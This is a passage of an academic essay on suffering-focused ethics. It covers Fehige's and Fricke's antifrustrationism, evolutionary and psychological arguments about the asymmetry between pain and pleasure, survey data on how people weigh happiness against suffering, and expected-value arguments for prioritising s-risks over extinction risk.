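In an encyclopedia entry that Knutsson quotes, Arrhenius, Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö call theories like Fehige's "Schopenhauerian", because they imply that the best possible lives are merely neutral. They agree that this would defuse the Repugnant Conclusion by making it vacuously true, since no lives would be even barely worth living. In his dissertation, Arrhenius calls the claim that no lives are worth living implausible, but he grants that many of his own examples would lose their force if we accepted it.

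Arrhenius is best known for proving that no theory of population ethics can meet certain sets of conditions, all of which he finds hard to give up. Knutsson replies by rejecting some of the conditions. His main target is the *Non-Extreme Priority Condition*. Leave everyone else's life as it is and compare two additions to the population:

- $n$ people with very good lives and one person whose life is slightly bad
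- $n + 1$ people whose lives are all just barely good

The condition requires that, for some number $n$, the first addition is at least as good as the second. Knutsson rejects this, though many people would readily accept it, because it lets some people's gains make up for another person's bad life. Arrhenius argues that a more general version of the condition has the much nastier implication that enough very good lives can make up for any number of hellish ones. Knutsson takes this as confirmation that he was right to reject the condition.

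He is right that an impossibility proof is only as strong as its conditions. But you can reject these trade-offs without becoming an antifrustrationist. Someone who gives severe suffering lexical priority, and counts happiness when outcomes contain equal amounts of it, also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. She can still say that people who get 99 of their 100 wishes have good lives, provided that none of them suffers severely. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a reason to reject simple addition, but it doesn't show that satisfied preferences have no value.

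### From counting suffering to counting preferences

Fricke turns to preferences after finding the other forms of negative utilitarianism unsatisfactory. He first rejects weak priority and its factor $k$. He says we can put happiness and suffering on a common scale only by asking people how much of one they would accept in return for the other. If a woman would rather have a certain pleasure and a certain pain than neither, it is hard to see how we could tell her that she needs $k$ times as much pleasure. This is a serious objection to using $k$ within one person's life. It is less clear that it applies between people, since we cannot infer from the woman's willingness to accept her own pain for her own pleasure how much of her pleasure would justify a stranger's pain.

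Counting only suffering unpleasantly implies that a painless death would be good for almost everyone, since almost everyone will suffer a little more before they die. So Fricke tries letting people's happiness make up for their own suffering but not for anyone else's. The table shows two people, here called Ann and Ben, in three possible worlds, with the best total under each way of counting in bold.

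| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's happiness and suffering | 2 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 6 |
| Ben's happiness and suffering | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Happiness minus suffering | −1 | 0 | **1** |
| Suffering only | **−6** | −7 | −7 |
| Uncompensated suffering only | −3 | **−2** | −4 |

Each count favours a different world. The classical utilitarian chooses World 3, where Ben's gain outweighs Ann's misery. Someone who counts only suffering chooses World 1, although Ann herself is better off overall in World 2. The third count favours World 2, which seems sensible. But it also implies that we should kill any number of happy people if that is the only way to make one wretched life slightly less wretched, because a happy person's death adds no uncompensated suffering. Fricke concludes that the problem is treating death as a minor evil.

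Counting frustrated preferences fixes this, because most people strongly want to go on living. Chao uses the same point to answer the charge that negative utilitarians must favour destroying the world. The view has more trouble with birth, because anyone who is born will certainly have some unmet preferences, while a child who is never conceived has none to frustrate. It follows that the best thing parents could do for their children would be not to have them. Fricke reports that many philosophers see this as a fatal weakness, and he cites Singer among them, though Singer had himself compared preferences with debts.

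An antifrustrationist can point out that many people badly want children, so having them may still be the lesser evil. Fricke answers that this counts only the parents' interests, and that the child's interests would still weigh against being born. Knutsson sees no problem here, since he thinks creating people has such serious moral drawbacks that a theory needn't permit it.

### Versions that allow people to have children

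Fricke's own solution is to count only those frustrated preferences that the person acting could have satisfied. Suppose a couple's wish for a child has a strength of 1. If they have the child and then put themselves first, they will leave the child with frustrated wishes of strength 3 that they could have satisfied, so they shouldn't have the child. If their wish had a strength of 2 and the child's unmet wishes a strength of 1, they could have the child. The child's frustrated wishes that they could do nothing about don't count against them, unless the child's life would be so bad that the child would prefer never to have been conceived, because they could have satisfied that preference by not conceiving.

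Fricke's rule fits ordinary opinion much better, but he makes clear that it is a rule for people making choices, not a ranking of worlds. Suffering that nobody could have prevented may be bad in itself, but on his account it is not a moral evil. His rule therefore avoids ranking a nearly perfect world below an empty one, but it does not provide the comparison of outcomes that Fehige set out to give.

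Chao keeps a ranking but bases it on the *average* frustration per person. People may then have children as long as they expect the children to be less frustrated than average. This version has counterintuitive implications, although Chao says it has none. Suppose a world contains one person whose frustration has a strength of 100, and nine people are added at 90 each. The average falls from 100 to 91, so the change counts as an improvement, although total frustration rises from 100 to 910. The view is therefore of little use to anyone worried about suffering on an astronomical scale, because it can rank a world with more suffering as better.

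Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces preferences with two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life. Wants that advertisers have created, such as the want for a new smartphone every other year, don't count. Because he considers the second need as important as the first, he holds that killing people against their will is usually wrong, even if it would reduce suffering. When one being's needs conflict with another's, he defers judgment and considers other factors, such as logic, common sense and proportionality. He treats having children as such a case, and finds a strong presumption against it but reaches no final verdict.

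Häyry's version avoids the problem that many frustrated mild wishes can together outweigh an agony, at least where those wishes aren't needs. But he has to decide which wants are needs, and he posits his two needs instead of deriving them from what people care about. A subjectivist who accepts them must therefore have her own reason to care about them more than about everything else people want.

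## Do evolution and psychology undermine the asymmetry?

The thought experiments about Kate's pill, the meditating monks and the traveller between two planets persuade us only if we trust our reactions to them. Natural selection shaped the brains that produce those reactions, and it favoured brains that kept bodies alive and reproducing, whether or not they weighed pleasure and pain correctly. Critics of suffering-focused ethics often conflate the claim that animals like us can suffer more intensely than we can enjoy ourselves with the claim that suffering counts for more than happiness even when the two are equally intense. Evolution might explain both, which would make the first claim more believable but might make the second less so.

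### Why an injury hurts more than a meal pleases

Suppose a young antelope can expect to have ten more offspring. If a lion kills her, she loses all ten. A good meal might add only a hundredth to that number, since she will be hungry again tomorrow, and a successful mating adds only one. So one bad event can lower her expected number of offspring far more than any one good event can raise it. If stronger feelings steer behaviour more forcefully, an antelope whose pain and fear are no stronger than her pleasure in grass will sometimes keep grazing when she should run. She will tend to leave fewer descendants than an antelope with stronger pain, and over many generations the worst pains will come to exceed the best pleasures.

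Vinding sets out this account in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He considers the objection that a man who wins great power may have a huge number of children, so that winning adds more children than dying would prevent. He doesn't find this wholly convincing, because the man would have to father his children one at a time, while his death would rule out all the remaining ones at once.

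He has more doubts about the step from reproductive gains to pleasures. Perhaps the antelope eats because hunger bothers her, not because grass delights her. Felt needs would then drive her both to eat and to flee, and the need to flee would be stronger. On this model, the imbalance is between strong and weak needs, and pleasure may be only relief, as Gloor's tranquilism implies. The model explains hunger better than it explains a child's delight at an unexpected balloon.

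### Shulman's engineered minds

If reproduction explains the imbalance between pain and pleasure, designed minds need not share it. The researcher Carl Shulman drew this inference in a 2012 blog post, *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* He imagined one kind of hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy, and another built to do the same for pain. His default expectation, "by symmetry", was that the first would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as the second would of pain. He granted that an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury, since death reduces reproductive success more than one sex act increases it. But he saw "nothing problematic about the idea of much more intense pleasures".

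We can easily imagine a mind with the opposite imbalance. Suppose an engineer builds a prospecting machine that finds nothing on most days and a rich seam about once a year. If she wants to guide it with as little feeling as possible, she might make it feel nothing on ordinary days and intense pleasure when it finds the seam. The imbalance is reversed because the rare, momentous event in the machine's life is a success rather than a death, as it is for the antelope.

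Even if Shulman is right, he hasn't shown that happiness and suffering count equally. Suppose a civilisation spends $E_1$ joules on pleasure and $E_2$ joules on pain. Someone who gives suffering weak priority, with a factor of $k$, values the result at

$$hE_1 - k\,dE_2.$$

If $h = d$, this is positive whenever $E_1 > kE_2$. For a classical utilitarian, $k$ is 1, so the civilisation only needs to devote more to pleasure than to pain. But if the pain is severe, no ratio of $E_1$ to $E_2$ is high enough for someone who gives severe suffering lexical priority. If $h = d$, there is one less reason for pessimism about the future, but that doesn't determine what $k$ should be.

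Vinding's main reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering is essentially that the objection assumes, without argument, that pleasure can outweigh suffering. Shulman wrote that intense pleasures combined with great pains could be "satisfying on balance". Vinding asks whom this would satisfy, since some of the beings in pain would say that nothing could make up for it. He also doubts that designers will be free to remove the imbalance, because if intense suffering motivated animals well in the past, it may do the same for future minds that have to compete.

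Knutsson doubts that the equation means anything yet. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. We can't answer, because nobody has defined a unit of either, and he thinks pleasure and pain are in much the same position. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a subject can notice. But this measure might seem wrong for hardware designed to produce such differences, since it could produce a great many without suffering especially severely. Knutsson also points out that pain could reach far greater peaks than pleasure even if both took the same energy per unit. And the equation leaves out the resources needed to build the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

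Shulman's argument is still a problem for anyone who relies on thought experiments about human lives. A reader who judges that forty years of bliss can't make up for a week of torture may be comparing the worst pain humans can feel with a much milder pleasure. Her verdict might then reflect that difference in intensity, and to find out, she would need to compare a pain with an equally intense pleasure.

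Some suffering-focused writers say they have made comparisons of this kind. Vinding quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who has the same intuition even when the happiness is clearly more intense than the suffering. He also cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports bliss from deep meditation, MDMA and laughing fits, and still argues that pleasure as a positive "does not exist". These are the right comparisons, but they come from a few people with an unusual interest in the question, and it is hard to compare how intense remembered bliss and a remembered toothache were. Vinding adds that inexperience may also make us underestimate suffering, because most of us are far from having felt the worst of it.

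### Negativity bias, loss aversion and mood

Psychologists have found in many settings that bad events affect people more than good events of similar size, a pattern they call negativity bias. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) suggest that evolution may have produced mechanisms that put avoiding harm before pursuing benefits. This might explain why the worst suffering feels more intense than the best happiness, and perhaps also why some people give suffering more weight than happiness even when the two are equally intense.

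Vinding denies that negativity bias is really a bias. If we feel bad things more powerfully than good ones, he argues, that is a fact about our lives and a reason to focus on suffering. This is a good answer for feelings, but the research also covers judgements. Caviola and colleagues cite a finding that people consider a man immoral if he has done two highly immoral things, even if he has done many more highly moral ones. This is a judgement of someone else's acts, not a report of feelings. It isn't obviously a mistake, since rescuing swimmers does not cancel out two murders. To call the judgement biased, we would first need to know how much the rescues ought to count.

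Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we welcome an equal gain, is a weaker candidate. Vinding notes that researchers usually study it with money, which has little to do with suffering as such. Someone with $10,000 also has good reason to mind losing it more than she would welcome another $10,000, because the first $10,000 is worth more to her than the second. That can't explain why people are loss-averse about a few dollars, but even an irrational dislike of losses needn't favour reducing suffering.

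Vinding makes a similar point about risk aversion, the preference for safe options over risky ones. His example offers a choice between two options:

- a gamble with a 95% chance of 500 units of happiness and a 5% chance of only 10, for an expected 475.5 units
- a certain outcome with 1,000,000 units of happiness and 999,525 units of suffering, which a classical utilitarian values at 475

A risk-averse classical utilitarian might choose the certain outcome and so accept enormous suffering to avoid the chance of a small gain.

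Critics also suspect that suffering-focused people are just depressed. Vinding says that he and most people who know him consider him happy and exuberant, and that he used to be a classical utilitarian who rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand. He also mentions a friend whose heartbreak made him more sympathetic to these views. The heartbreak may have taught the friend how bad suffering can be, or it may have distorted his judgement, and we can't tell which from the story alone. Caviola and colleagues provide better evidence. They asked people how happy they were, both at that moment and in general, and found no correlation with how heavily they weighed suffering. But their participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't rule out that mood matters among the few people who make reducing suffering their life's work.

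### How people weigh happiness against suffering in surveys

The same researchers ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. In the first, they divided 474 people into two groups. One group considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. The group said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group, who considered the happy and unhappy moments within each inhabitant's life, gave an average of 75%.

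Torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, however, so this result doesn't separate the claim about value from the claim about experience. In the next experiment, 356 people saw a scale from −100, the worst imaginable suffering, to +100, the best imaginable bliss, with −1 and +1 as very mild states. We can work out what weight their answers imply. If a share $p$ of people are happy at level $a$ and the rest are unhappy at level $-b$, then the world breaks even under weak priority when $pa = k(1-p)b$, which gives

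$$k = \frac{pa}{(1-p)\,b}.$$

The table takes "extreme" to mean 100 and "mild" to mean 1.

| Happiness and suffering in the world | Share of happy people that participants required | Share at which a classical utilitarian breaks even | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extreme | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Both mild | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1% | about 160 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 99% | about 0.05 |

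The first two rows suggest a modest priority for suffering. But the third implies that suffering counts 160 times as much as happiness, and the fourth only a twentieth as much. Participants' answers shifted in the right direction as the intensities changed, but by far too little to imply a stable weight. Many participants may have been using a much simpler rule, such as that a world is good if a clear majority of its people are happy.

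A third experiment comes closest to testing the claim about value on its own. The researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral. Participants still required about 62% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy about 60% of the time, an asymmetry of about one and a half to one. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said that 50% or 51% was enough, which means they weighed happiness and suffering about equally.

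The asymmetry disappeared when participants were asked about adding people. In one experiment, 157 participants rated how adding one person would change a world of a million neutral people, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). A maximally happy person scored 5.06 and a maximally unhappy one 3.08, which are about equally far from the midpoint of 4. The researchers found the same symmetry with 369 other participants, whether the world was empty or already had ten billion people in it. This counts against the idea, which Gloor appealed to, that most people see little value in creating happy lives. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears (2019), only 15% of participants thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's decision to have the child.

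The asymmetry returned when populations were large. Another 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one, the average rating for happy civilisations fell from 5.12 for thousands of people to 3.71 for billions. For unhappy civilisations it fell from 3.04 to 2.32. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* takes such results to mean that the public would, on average, give priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. But several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. Participants also gave a median ideal size of 100 for a civilisation of unhappy people, whereas someone trying to minimise suffering would have said zero.

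Other answers are hard for anyone to defend. On average, participants preferred a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the additional people raised the average. Yet they rejected this principle when asked about it in the abstract. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, asked what philosophers should infer from such seemingly inconsistent views. They can at least infer that giving suffering more weight is common and not confined to depressed philosophers, but they can't infer how much more weight people give it. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report and calculates a negative total for the world. That calculation requires a weight that stays the same from one question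 to another, but these participants did not weigh suffering consistently.

A much smaller study found a much stronger asymmetry. According to Caviola and colleagues, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused. When asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody named less than 800 minutes. If the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. But pressing the button means hurting someone, and a person can refuse to do that without thinking the outcome would be worse.

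### Biases towards life and happiness

We may also be biased against focusing on suffering. Vinding gives a chapter of his book to these biases, and he thinks they are stronger and more numerous than the biases in favor of focusing on it.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes how much good a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of bad from how much bad she expects relative to good. Much of Vinding's list concerns these expectations. People underestimate their chances of divorce or cancer, and the feelings attached to bad memories tend to fade faster than those attached to good ones. In a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, students whose phones buzzed at random times said that 72% of the moments just before were not worth reliving. Metzinger admits that the result isn't significant, and a person may not want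 to relive ten minutes at a bus stop even if she didn't suffer there.

Such biases could make us too optimistic about the future, but they don't show that we give suffering too little weight. Vinding thinks pessimism has little bearing on how bad suffering is, because it distorts only our estimates of what will happen. The same must be true of optimism.

Other biases on his list affect the weighing itself. A comfortable person can't vividly imagine agony, so she may treat it as a larger version of discomfort. She also has a motive to believe that agony isn't so bad, because believing otherwise is unpleasant and might require her to act. Few of us would accept a hundred dollars in exchange for a stranger being tortured for an hour, yet we feel free to keep a hundred dollars that might prevent an hour of torture. Vinding attributes this to a bias toward excusing harm we merely allow, though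 people who think inflicting harm is worse than allowing it won't see this as a bias.

Metzinger thinks our deepest bias is an "existence bias" that makes us do almost anything to go on living. Natural selection would have weeded out those who readily concluded that life wasn't worth its pains. This gives Fehige and Knutsson a reply to people who find it absurd that an empty world could be the best one, since we would probably find the idea absurd even if it were true. Writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding adds that we use positive and negative numbers almost everywhere, which may lead us to assume that experiences also come in opposites that cancel out.

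These explanations are plausible, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on the judgement at issue. A drive to stay alive doesn't necessarily make people favour creating billions of strangers. We also can't settle the matter by counting biases, especially when a defender of one side compiled the list.

### Street's dilemma and the badness of pain

All these arguments target particular judgements. In *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2019) calls such arguments local and contrasts them with global ones, which aim to undermine all our ethical beliefs, or all those we understand as realists do.

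*A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (Street 2006) makes the best-known global argument. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value, such as our own survival and our children's welfare. Street asks how these values are related to the independent truths that realists believe in. If they are unrelated, expecting our values to match the truth is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, because we would arrive only by luck. Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks this is bad science, because our ancestors' care for their children is fully explained by the fact that parents who cared for their children left more descendants. Adding that such care is objectively good explains nothing more.

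The belief that pain is bad seems easy to explain by evolution, since creatures that didn't mind injury would soon have died out, but some philosophers think it survives debunking. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution can explain why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why some of us accept universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Making sacrifices for distant strangers doesn't help us pass on our genes, so they think we must have reached this principle by reasoning. But the principle doesn't establish that pain is bad for people. If evolution debunks that belief, we can't use universal benevolence to conclude that we should relieve strangers' pain. And if the belief survives even though evolution favoured it, the preference for our own families might survive as well.

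Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, takes up their argument. Our ancestors needed to hate pain to survive, but they didn't need to believe that pain makes the world worse. An antelope can escape a lion without any beliefs about value, so the usual evolutionary account explains the hatred but not the belief. A sceptic could answer that the belief is useful in a social species, because someone who convinces others that his pain matters is more likely to get help. Or the belief may be a by-product, since people readily conclude that whatever they all hate must be bad. So the belief may have an evolutionary origin even if survival didn't require it.

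Hewitt's argument from introspection gives realists another reply. If badness is part of how pain feels, we don't have to infer it from an evolved attitude. On this view, pain is no less bad because our capacity to feel it evolved. Street would say that this badness still depends on our reactions, as she did about the person who comes to enjoy a stinging sensation. Delon's *Strangers to ourselves* makes a more direct challenge, using Nietzsche to argue that the origins of our attitudes to suffering should make us doubt that it is bad in itself.

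None of these defences protects the priority of suffering over happiness. Universal benevolence covers other people's joy as well as their pain, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer treat happiness and suffering symmetrically. We could also make Bramble's point about pleasure, since evolution required us to want it but not to believe that it makes the world better. Vinding's first premise, that suffering is bad, may therefore survive Street's dilemma, but his second, that extreme suffering matters more than anything else, is still vulnerable to it.

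### Why realists have more to lose than subjectivists

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is poor evidence of a fact. Let $A$ be the claim that extreme suffering outweighs every good, and let $I$ be the fact that this seems true to us. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid I)}{P(\text{not }A\mid I)}=\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(I\mid \text{not }A)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

If evolution would have made $A$ seem true whether or not it was, then the first fraction on the right is 1, and the intuition shouldn't make us more confident in $A$. This doesn't show that $A$ is false, but a realist who learns this about her intuition needs other evidence, and Vinding's evidence for his second premise consists largely of intuitions about cases.

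The argument works differently on a subjectivist, who thinks there is no independent fact that her attitude could fail to track. Kahane notes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that such arguments presuppose that values are objective, and that people often overlook this. A subjectivist who gives suffering priority isn't treating her concern as evidence of an independent moral fact, so learning that it would be bad evidence doesn't by itself undermine her position. The concern's origin matters only if learning about it makes her stop endorsing the concern.

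Suppose someone traces her priority on suffering to two years of depression. She may decide that she learned from the illness how bad life can get, and keep the priority. Or she may decide that the priority was a product of the illness, which she doesn't want to determine her goals. The origin alone doesn't require either response, but facts can still change her mind. If she prioritized suffering only because she thought that every possible mind must feel pain more strongly than pleasure, and Shulman convinces her otherwise, she no longer has a reason for the priority.

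This also limits how each side can use Vinding's list of biases. If a realist dismisses our attachment to existence because natural selection produced it, she has to explain why she trusts our horror of agony, which natural selection also produced. Kahane argues that such selective debunking is incompatible with Street's more sweeping argument. A subjectivist can call a person's attitude biased only by a standard that person already accepts. She can tell a woman who wants to prevent as much agony as possible that she is neglecting fish because they can't scream. But if a man values the survival of humanity above the prevention of agony, and still does after hearing how he came to value it, neither he nor the subjectivist can claim that evolution has misled the other.

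## From disvaluing suffering to prioritising s-risks

Someone who wants to prevent as much agony as possible could work on cancer pain or factory farming. Persuading them to work on s-risks instead requires an argument with at least five premises.

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Preventing suffering has priority over creating happiness. | Moral |
| Future beings count as much as those alive now. | Moral |
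| The future may contain vastly more beings than the present. | Empirical |
| The worst futures hold much of the expected suffering. | Empirical |
| We can make some of these futures less likely. | Empirical |

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, concludes from similar premises that at least a moderate focus on s-risks is justified. The argument also assumes that we should choose by *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

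None of the argument's premises is metaethical, so Vinding and Tomasik can both accept its conclusion, even if Vinding takes "has priority" to state a fact and Tomasik takes it to express what he cares about. But Vinding can say that people who reject the priority on suffering are mistaken and have as much reason to prevent s-risks as he does. For Tomasik, the argument gives a reason only to people who share his concern.

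### How a 1% risk can dominate

Suppose the future has a 99% chance of containing 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a 1% chance of containing 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. Expected happiness and suffering are then

$$E(H)=0.99\times 100=99,\qquad E(S)=0.99\times 5+0.01\times 1000=14.95.$$

The unlikely case accounts for 10 of the 14.95 expected units of suffering, or about two thirds. If a unit of suffering weighs as much as $k$ units of happiness, the expected value of this future is $99-14.95k$, which is negative once $k$ exceeds about 6.6. A classical utilitarian, for whom $k$ is 1, should welcome this future, but someone for whom $k$ is 10 should think it worse than nothing, even though it will almost certainly contain twenty times as much happiness as suffering.

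Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice, given what we know about the world. *Downside-focused* views mainly recommend making bad futures less likely, and *upside-focused* views mainly recommend securing very good ones. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused, even though it weighs happiness and suffering equally, because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If classical utilitarians became convinced that the future would be terrible and that they could add little happiness to it, their view would become downside-focused without any change in their values.

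We can extend the example to show why the two groups set different priorities. Suppose humanity might also die out early, which would be worth 0. A donor can pay to move one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, or to move a hundredth of a percentage point from the terrible future to the ordinary one. The values of these projects are

$$\text{preventing extinction: } 0.01\,(99-14.95k)=0.99-0.1495k,$$

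$$\text{reducing the s-risk: } 0.0001\,(100+995k)=0.01+0.0995k.$$

When $k$ is 1, preventing extinction is worth 0.84 and reducing the s-risk is worth 0.11. When $k$ is 5, they are worth 0.24 and 0.51. Reducing the s-risk becomes worth more when $k$ exceeds about 3.9, so a donor can put s-risks first while still thinking that the future is worth having. If work on the s-risk were ten times less effective, this threshold would be about 6.2.

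For the real future, Gloor puts the dividing line much higher. He estimates very roughly that a view becomes downside-focused if it gives extreme suffering about 100 times the weight of the best possible happiness, though he warns that neither has a proper unit. When Caviola and colleagues asked people about equally extreme happiness and suffering, the answers implied a factor of 2.6. Most of the public is therefore probably upside-focused by Gloor's standard, insofar as people have a stable weighting.

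Gloor thinks suffering-focused people should try to make cosmic-scale suffering less likely rather than try to create a paradise. He imagines a 10% chance that life stays on Earth and goes on as it does now, and another 10% chance that space settlement produces suffering on a cosmic scale. In this case, lowering the chance of the cosmic disaster by one percentage point would prevent much more suffering than turning the earthbound future into a paradise.

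### Do the worst futures hold most of the suffering?

The example assumes that one bad case accounts for most of the expected suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann examines whether this is likely. One possible test is whether the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of the expected suffering. Another uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it, and Baumann suggests 0.75 as a cut-off. The example easily passes the 1% test but has a Gini coefficient of only about 0.66, so even here, whether the worst case "dominates" depends on the measure.

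Baumann thinks we could model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as what powerful actors value and how far they cooperate. Such a product is roughly log-normally distributed, with a parameter $\sigma$ that describes how widely the outcomes are spread. Nobody knows the value of $\sigma$ for the future of civilisation. The worst 1% of futures account for about 9% of the expected suffering if $\sigma$ is 1, about 37% if it is 2, and about 75% if it is 3.

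Comparisons with other bad things support the premise only moderately. A few enormous wars account for a large share of war deaths, but it isn't obvious that the worst crimes do more total harm than the many lesser ones. People often name factory farming as by far the largest source of suffering that humans cause today, but Baumann thinks industrial fishing or insect farming might rival it. Although he co-founded an organisation that focuses above all on s-risks, he recommends spending a significant share of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes.

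The worst futures may also be the hardest to change. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann says that most s-risks are probably things nobody has thought of yet. He suggests addressing conditions that make many s-risks more likely, such as dysfunctional politics. This avoids relying entirely on one far-fetched scenario, but makes it hard to tell whether the work has reduced any s-risk.

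### Extinction or s-risks first?

Most s-risks require a civilisation that spreads into space, so preventing extinction makes both wonderful and terrible futures more likely. Gloor therefore thinks preventing extinction is an unpromising and possibly slightly harmful goal for people with downside-focused views. He makes an exception for extinction caused by AI, since the AI might itself spread into space.

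He is less sure about nuclear war and pandemics. He thinks there is at least an 80% chance that they would only delay space settlement, because some people would probably survive and rebuild. The rebuilt civilisation might well have worse values or politics than ours, so even someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to prevent such catastrophes.

A common argument for preventing extinction is that it keeps our options open. If our descendants conclude that reducing suffering has priority, they can decide not to settle space. Gloor replies that we have least reason to worry about descendants wise enough to make this decision, because most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which such people are not in charge.

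Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, agree that keeping our options open is worth little, but still argue that preventing extinction is good on most views that judge actions by their consequences. Future people may be indifferent to some things we value, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. Even factory farming exists because people want meat, not because they want to hurt animals. So if future people can get what they want, the result should on average be good.

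In a long critique of this argument, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that it probably works for utilitarians who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. But he argues that if no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, good intentions won't be enough, because future people will create some extreme suffering while pursuing other things. Like Gloor, he points to factory farming, which grew even as people came to care more about animals. He also expects the values that spread furthest to be those that favour spreading life, whatever that life is like.

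Brauner and Grosse-Holz had anticipated part of this objection. They grant that strongly suffering-focused people have little to gain from settling space, but point out that if humans die out, aliens or another species that evolves on Earth may settle it instead. Let $p$ be the probability of this and $x$ the number of times worse such a settlement would be than a human one. If human settlement would be bad overall, our survival is still the lesser evil when

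$$px>1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad x>\frac{1}{p}.$$

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that $p$ is 30%, which means the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as us. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect this. Another species might take millions of years to evolve and would then reach less of the universe, so it would have to be even worse than that.

Future humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that altruistic efforts will exceed efforts in the opposite direction by 40 to 1. DiGiovanni would accept at most 10 to 1, and that change alone reverses the result of their calculation. I would not trust either ratio, since nobody has observed an alien civilisation or a human one in space, and none of them treats the calculation as robust.

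Brauner and Grosse-Holz's best reply is probably that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and international coordination, which almost everyone has reason to want. DiGiovanni accepts this but says that people who want more coordination should promote it directly. He concludes that preventing extinction isn't robustly good and that reducing s-risks is a better bet, but not that anyone should make extinction more likely.

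### Deference and personal goals

Suppose a woman sets $k$ at 20 and then learns that equally careful people set it at 1. If she is a realist, she should consider that she may have got a fact wrong. If she gives her own figure a probability of 25% and theirs 75%, the weighted average is 5.75, which is below 6.6, so she should now think the future in the example is worth having. If she gives each figure 50%, the average is 10.5, and she should not think the future is worth having.

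This calculation assumes that a unit of happiness means the same on both views. It also fails if she gives any probability to lexical priority, because lexical priority behaves like an infinite $k$ and would dominate the average however unlikely she thought it was. To avoid such results, Gloor gives more weight to an imagined parliament in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to its probability. DiGiovanni adds that moral uncertainty should move classical utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views towards each other's positions.

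A subjectivist can keep her $k$ at 20, as Gloor's account of life goals allows. But three of the five premises are empirical, and she has as much reason as anyone else to defer to others on those. If careful people think the terrible future has a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, she can't defend the higher figure by appealing to her life goals.

It may also seem presumptuous to let one person's goal bear on the fate of trillions. A subjectivist can answer that anyone who tries to influence the far future, including people who want to fill it with happy beings, does so for the sake of something they care about. That reasonably explains why she spends her own career on s-risks, but not why her goal should override the goals of people who want to have descendants. Gloor sees morality as containing both care for others and respect for what they want from their lives, and only the care might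 be downside-focused.

Her choice of methods therefore matters. Suppose 99% of the beings in a vast future are well off and 1% are in misery. Nearly everyone could support a project that relieves the 1%, but very few would support one that prevents that future altogether.

### Would it be better to destroy the world?

Critics of negative utilitarianism most often object that it would oblige anyone who could destroy the world to do so. Weak priority doesn't automatically escape this objection. In the example, anyone who sets $k$ above 6.6 and judges acts only by their expected consequences ought to prefer a painless end to everything.

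Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, notes that people who make this objection often hold another consequentialist view, usually traditional utilitarianism. He argues that such views face an objection about as strong. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, traditional utilitarians would have to approve. On their view, the future in the example is worth 84.05, so they ought to replace everyone with a population worth 85.

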